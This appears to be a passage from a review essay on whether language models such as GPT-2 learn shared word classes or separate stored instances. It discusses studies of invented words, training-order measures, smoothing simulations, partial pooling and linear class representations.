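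z − (z · d)d + αd.

The first two terms remove z's component along the direction, and the last adds back a chosen amount, α. Each model then translated a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", which ended with the artificial word and gave no clue to the English article. As α rose from the average for consonant words to the average for vowel words, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The preference for "a" was stronger, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English.

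Everything else about each artificial word stayed the same while α changed, so this one property must have caused the change in article. Behaviour on regular cases cannot provide this kind of evidence. An exemplar model could produce the same switch only by giving this property enough weight to outweigh the others, and the property would then function as a feature. Kim and Lee found similar effects for choices between word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but the effects did not extend to direct questions about how words sound. Kim and Lee describe the models' behaviour as rule-like but do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule.

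Speech models learn directly from recorded sound. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) examined words such as "cats", "dogs" and "horses", whose endings have three different sounds. It found that a model trained without labels represents the regularity that governs all three. This representation appeared in the first layer, was clearest in the middle layers, and covered verbs as well as plural nouns.

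*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) suggests that a network may need training on a labelled task, such as transcribing speech, to abstract some regularities. In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, distinguishes words, and people allow for the surrounding tones when they identify one. The paper found no sign of this adjustment in the similarities between the internal representations of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained without labels. Classifiers trained on those representations detected some adjustment, but did not match people's performance on isolated syllables.

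### More examples and missing examples

Training a network on more members of a class does not always help it with new ones, as it should if the network has learned what the class has in common. In some irregular Spanish verbs, a few forms share an unusual stem, as "hago" and "haga" do in "hacer". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained five kinds of transformer on data in which such verbs made up between 10% and 90% of the total, then tested them on 15 invented verbs. The models produced the expected stem 43% to 49% of the time when trained with 10%, but 32% to 42% of the time with 90%. People produced it 33% of the time. The extra verbs did help the models with real verbs, so the models may have learned more about individual stems and less about how to extend the pattern.

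English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and the same is true of "afraid" and "awake". People extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type, apparently because they have noticed that such words do not appear before nouns. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models of various sizes also extend the restriction.

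The larger models could interpret new combinations of words and constructions, even when the words were invented. For example, a model that has learned what people drink can interpret "I drank the bottle" as referring to the bottle's contents. But even the largest models did not avoid putting invented adjectives of the "asleep" type before nouns. Bonial and colleagues' explanation is that text records the combinations people use but not the ones they avoid.

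This explanation is incomplete, because training a language model to predict the next word also lowers the probability of words that do not appear. Each time "the" precedes some other word, "asleep" becomes slightly less probable in that position. A model could therefore learn to avoid "the asleep cat" as a fact about "asleep" alone. To avoid the same mistake with an invented adjective, it would have to treat "asleep", "afraid" and "awake" as a class and apply their shared restriction to a new member.

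## Whether class knowledge or item knowledge is learned first

Fully trained language models usually contain information about both classes of words and individual words, so it is hard to tell from the finished model how it acquired either kind. Some researchers have therefore studied which kind appears first during training.

The order seems to decide between the views. If a network stores separate instances, its knowledge of a verb starts with the few sentences in which the verb has occurred. Verbs should then differ haphazardly at first, and classes should appear only as the records accumulate. If the network learns shared features, whatever it learns from "give" also changes its predictions for "sell", so classes should separate before their members do. (The theory of linear networks, in which the strongest modes develop first, leads to the same expectation.)

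Researchers who study children also disagree about which kind of knowledge comes first. Young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard with it, which suggests that they start from instances. But they also understand sentences with invented verbs, and they apply general patterns too broadly in errors such as "you can't happy me".

### Following GPT-2 through training

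In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, using 450 checkpoints saved over 400,000 training steps. They chose 35 dative verbs, such as "give", which take a recipient after "to", along with 36 verbs of motion, 16 reciprocal verbs, such as "speak", and 16 "spray-load" verbs. Each test sentence stopped just before a noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the". They compared dative verbs with motion verbs, which both take "to", and reciprocal verbs with spray-load verbs, which both take "with", so the preposition could not explain any difference.

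For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions over all its sentences. They then compared verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If H(P) is the entropy of a set of probabilities P, meaning the sum of −p log p, the divergence is

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2.

It is 0 when two verbs lead to identical predictions and about 0.69 when their predictions have nothing in common. Suppose a model considers only four nouns:

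| verb | family | public | airport | scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sell | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| go | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| walk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The divergence between "give" and "sell" is 0.105, and the divergence between "give" and "go" is 0.215.

Jian and Manning measured item learning as the average divergence between verbs of the same class. They measured class learning as the percentage of verbs that diverged reliably more from the other class than from their own, according to a rank-based statistical test.

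Dative and motion verbs separated by class about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. For the other two classes, both changes began at the same time. The separation between classes peaked at around step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and step 1,000 for the other pair, while verbs of the same class kept diverging until training ended. A 50-step lead is small in such a long run, but the pattern held in three runs from different random starting weights.

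Jian and Manning also checked whether a store of instances would behave differently on the same kind of text. They counted the words that occurred near each verb, added 0.5 to every count, and turned the counts into probabilities. In this baseline, verbs of the same class first became less alike because each had occurred with different words. They became more alike as the counts grew, and the classes separated only after that.

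A second experiment tested syntax. "The truck hadn't astounded" needs an object, but "The truck hadn't fallen" does not. "The person thinks that they sold the land to" needs another noun, but "The person that they sold the land to" does not, because "the person" already fills that role. Class differences again appeared as soon as any differences did. The difference between "astounded" and "fallen" appeared within 100 steps, those among the four verb classes after 100, and the relative-clause difference after 1,000.

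However, GPT-2 learned relative clauses for some verbs before others. The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs, so the model at first learned something narrower than a general rule. Jian and Manning conclude that abstraction drives learning in GPT-2, although the model has no built-in linguistic categories. They acknowledge that they studied one small model in one language, and that some constructions may emerge earlier because they are more frequent.

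### Memorizers that appear to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski challenged the inference from order to mechanism by applying the same measures to learners that could not have class knowledge. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some common to both classes, some common to its own class, and some largely its own. The learner estimated each verb's probabilities from that verb's observations alone:

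estimated probability of word t after verb v = (count of t after v + k) / (n + kV),

where n is the number of observations of the verb and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k acts like k imaginary observations of every word, so a large k makes each real observation matter less. Nothing the learner observes about one verb affects its estimates for another.

Suppose two verbs have each occurred once, followed by different words. If k is 0.01, the divergence between them is already 0.059. If k is 1, it is only 0.00017. Houghton and Kapatsinski counted items as learned once the average divergence within classes stayed above 0.01, and classes as learned once at least 10% of verbs passed the rank test. The results depended on k:

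| k | classes first | items first | same time | neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

They also simulated a learner without any random variation in its observations. Its estimates moved smoothly from equal probabilities for all words to the true probabilities for each verb:

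estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × true probabilities,

with α rising from near 0 to 1. This learner showed classes first in 85% of runs, items first in 12%, and neither in 3%. The exceptions occurred mostly when the words that distinguished the classes gave only a weak signal.

The order switched at a higher k when some verbs were much more frequent than others, as in real text. Even at k = 5, classes came first in only 51% of runs and items in 25%. The values of k therefore do not transfer directly to natural language, but the simulations still show that a learner with no class knowledge can appear to learn classes first.

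### A rank test and a threshold

The cause lies in how the measures work. The class test depends only on which divergences are larger, however small they all are. The item measure has to reach a fixed size. The four verbs in the table show what happens when the noiseless learner acquires each verb separately:

| α | divergence between "give" and "sell" | divergence between "give" and "go" |
|---|---|---|
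| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.215 |

At α = 0.1, "give" is already closer to "sell" than to "go", but the divergence within the class is far below the 0.01 threshold, which it reaches only when α is about 0.27. Both divergences initially grow roughly in proportion to α², so their order is correct from the start. With a full set of verbs, the rank test could therefore detect the classes long before the item measure reached its threshold.

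Random variation produces the opposite order, with item knowledge appearing first. When k is small, a few chance observations separate every verb from every other, including those in its own class. The item measure therefore crosses its threshold immediately, while the rank test succeeds only once the words shared by verbs of the same class outweigh those chance observations.

In GPT-2, the class differences were visible as soon as any divergence began to rise, whatever the threshold. This does not answer the objection, because the noiseless learner behaves the same way. Jian and Manning's baseline does not answer it either, because it used a single value of k. Houghton and Kapatsinski used invented probabilities instead of real text, so Jian and Manning could test the objection by repeating their word counts with larger values of k. As of early December 2026, they did not appear to have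 published a reply.

Two quite different mechanisms can fit GPT-2's behaviour, as with GPT-J's choices of endings for invented words, so the critique does not show that GPT-2 is a memorizer. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need results that a learner with separate records cannot produce for any value of k.

### Errors that separate records cannot produce

A learner that uses the smoothing formula can never make the error of ranking an unseen continuation above a seen one. A word that has never followed a verb gets a probability of k/(n + kV), which is lower than the probability of any word that has.

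Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found this error in small transformers. Their invented language had four broad categories, M, N, P and Q, which had 40 words each and always occurred in that order. Three of the categories had subcategories that restricted which words could follow which. For example, the smallest subcategories of P had ten words each, and each of those words could precede only ten of the 40 Q-words.

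The researchers trained 100 models, which on average learned the broad categories first, then the middle level, then the smallest subcategories. In one model they examined after 15,000 steps, the 40 most probable words after a P-word were all Q-words, but some that had never followed that kind of P-word in training ranked above others that had. Words from N and P had also never followed it in training, and none of them were in the top 40.

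This is better evidence of shared learning than the order of onsets, because the model must have applied what it learned from some P-words to others. But Wang and colleagues represented each word with only four numbers. That may have forced the models to share what they learned across words, and a larger model might have less need to do so.

People make a similar error when they learn a rule with exceptions. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort eight kinds of drawn insect, six of which followed a rule based on one feature. In the first block of trials, participants who saw all eight kinds in mixed order throughout sorted the two exceptions with 44% accuracy, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, because they applied what they had learned from the other insects. Two-layer networks trained on the same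 sequences showed a similar early preference for the rule.

Neither result rules out stored instances. In Nosofsky's exemplar model, similar stored instances could also produce the wrong answer for an exception. Houghton and Kapatsinski's memorizer is more extreme than psychology's exemplar models because it has no similarity function linking one verb to another. These errors are therefore evidence against completely separate records, but they don't show whether a network shares information through similarity between stored instances or through learned features.

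### Partial pooling

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that GPT-2 may resemble their learner with a large k because transformers perform partial pooling, combining evidence about one context with evidence from similar ones. Kapatsinski had tested this in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* by continuing GPT-2's training on three-token strings. The first token was one of 110 new tokens, the second was X or Y, and the third was A or B. The probability of A depended on both the first token and the second.

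After one pass through the strings, GPT-2 had learned how X and Y affected the probability of A, but treated all contexts ending in the same token alike. By the twentieth pass it distinguished them. Its predictions for rare contexts stayed closer to the average for X or Y than its predictions for common ones, and it relied more on that average when the average covered many different contexts. The predictions best matched the probabilities that had generated the data at around the eleventh pass. After that, GPT-2 gave more weight to the few observations it had of each rare context, and its predictions moved away from those probabilities.

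Pooling and smoothing both reduce the influence of single observations. Smoothing with a large k pulls the estimates for a rare verb towards equal probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, while pooling pulls them towards the estimates for similar verbs. After two occurrences of a rare dative verb, the smoothed learner would still give "family" and "airport" nearly the same probability unless one of them had occurred with it, whereas a learner that pooled across dative verbs would give "family" a higher probability. Evidence of pooling is therefore a reason to doubt that GPT-2 keeps its verbs separate.

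Houghton and Kapatsinski reply that pooling may reflect the geometry of distributed representations, without any explicit record of class membership. Kapatsinski's experiment can't settle this because X and Y were visible in the input, so GPT-2 could pool by relying on the token just before the prediction. Sentences don't label "give" as a dative verb, so the model must learn that dative verbs behave alike before it can pool across them.

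### Can the two kinds of knowledge be separated?

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether "class first or item first?" has an answer at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner with distributed representations knows a verb by the distribution of words and constructions that go with it.
2. Part of what makes the distribution of "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell" and not with "go".
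3. Learning the distribution of "give" therefore includes learning what places it in its class.
4. Class knowledge is therefore part of item knowledge, and there may be no clean boundary between them.
5. If so, the two onset measures do not track two separate events.

Ambridge had already come to a similar view, that traditional categories such as "determiner" are only human-readable approximations of the abstractions that people and networks form.

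The first premise fits the simulated learners, whose knowledge consists entirely of such distributions, but a network might encode a verb's class in other ways too. The second and third premises are plausible. The fourth does not follow from them, because even if one kind of knowledge includes another, a learner can have the second without the first. For example, knowing the exact time includes knowing the hour, but a person can know the hour without knowing the minute. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' models had at one stage learned that a Q-word came next but not which subcategory it belonged to.

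Each of the four verbs in the earlier table also has a class part and an item part. The average of "give" and "sell" is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), and "give" differs from it by (+0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). The classes differ along the direction (+1, +1, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to that difference. Removing the class direction leaves (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25) for "give" and (0.05, 0.45, 0.25, 0.25) for "sell". Neither verb now favours recipients over places, but the difference between the two verbs is unchanged.

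This works neatly because "give" and "sell" favour recipients equally strongly. If "give" favoured them more, removing the class direction would also remove part of what distinguishes it from "sell". The split also depends on the choice of verbs, since adding another dative verb would move the average and change what counts as peculiar to "give". Houghton and Kapatsinski are right that the representation alone doesn't fix the boundary. But for a given set of verbs, researchers can measure how far the two parts overlap.

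### Removing a class or withholding a verb

Researchers could test whether a language model uses class knowledge and item knowledge separately by removing the direction that separates dative from motion verbs in its internal representations. If it does, the two classes should become alike while "give" and "sell" remain as different as before; otherwise, the differences between individual verbs should shrink too.

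Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, came close to this test with classes such as countries and professions. They found directions for classes in the activations of four language models, then subtracted one class's direction and added another's. For example, they replaced "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the representation of "Paris". In Llama 3.1 8B, the new class became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% with random directions of the same size. They had learned the map that produces the directions from other branches of each hierarchy, so the method generalized to new cases.

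The results varied between models. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent class of an animal or plant correctly 80% of the time, but swapping them changed the answer in only 12% of cases. So a class can be readable from a representation even when changing the representation along that direction has little effect. Sakata and colleagues also cite earlier work on the vectors a model uses to produce words, which found that the direction for a broad class is orthogonal to the directions that distinguish its subclasses. This suggests that class knowledge and item knowledge are separable, but the experiment swapped class directions rather than removing them. A full test would also check whether the edited model could still distinguish Paris from Lyon.

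Researchers could also separate class knowledge from item knowledge without looking inside the network, by withholding training data. They could train one model on a whole text and another on the same text without the sentences in which "sell" precedes "to" and a recipient. Whatever the second model still predicts correctly about those sentences must come from other verbs or other uses of "sell". The difference between the models measures what the missing sentences contributed, much as Feldman defines the memorization of an example. This distinction would make sense even if both kinds of knowledge were stored in the same weights.

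English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and usually prefer the order that puts the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on about 88 million words learned this preference. It weakened when the researchers balanced the two orders in the training text, but remained even when they removed the sentences with either construction.

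Their search for these sentences was thorough. They checked by hand 4,000 sentences that the search had passed over and found only one it should have caught. To offset any others it missed, they added sentences with the opposite preference. In further experiments, they reordered the rest of the text so that longer phrases tended to come first, and the usual preference gradually disappeared. The models had evidently learned part of this preference from a general tendency in English. But that tendency covers many constructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model has learned about dative verbs as a class.

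*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) reports the closest result for individual verbs. It examined 26 verbs that had occurred in only one of the two dative constructions in the training text. In ordinary English, some of these verbs can take both constructions and others cannot. The models' preferences partly distinguished the two groups. Counting each verb's own dative sentences would not show which verbs allow the missing construction, so the models must have drawn on other uses of these verbs or on what they had learned from other verbs.
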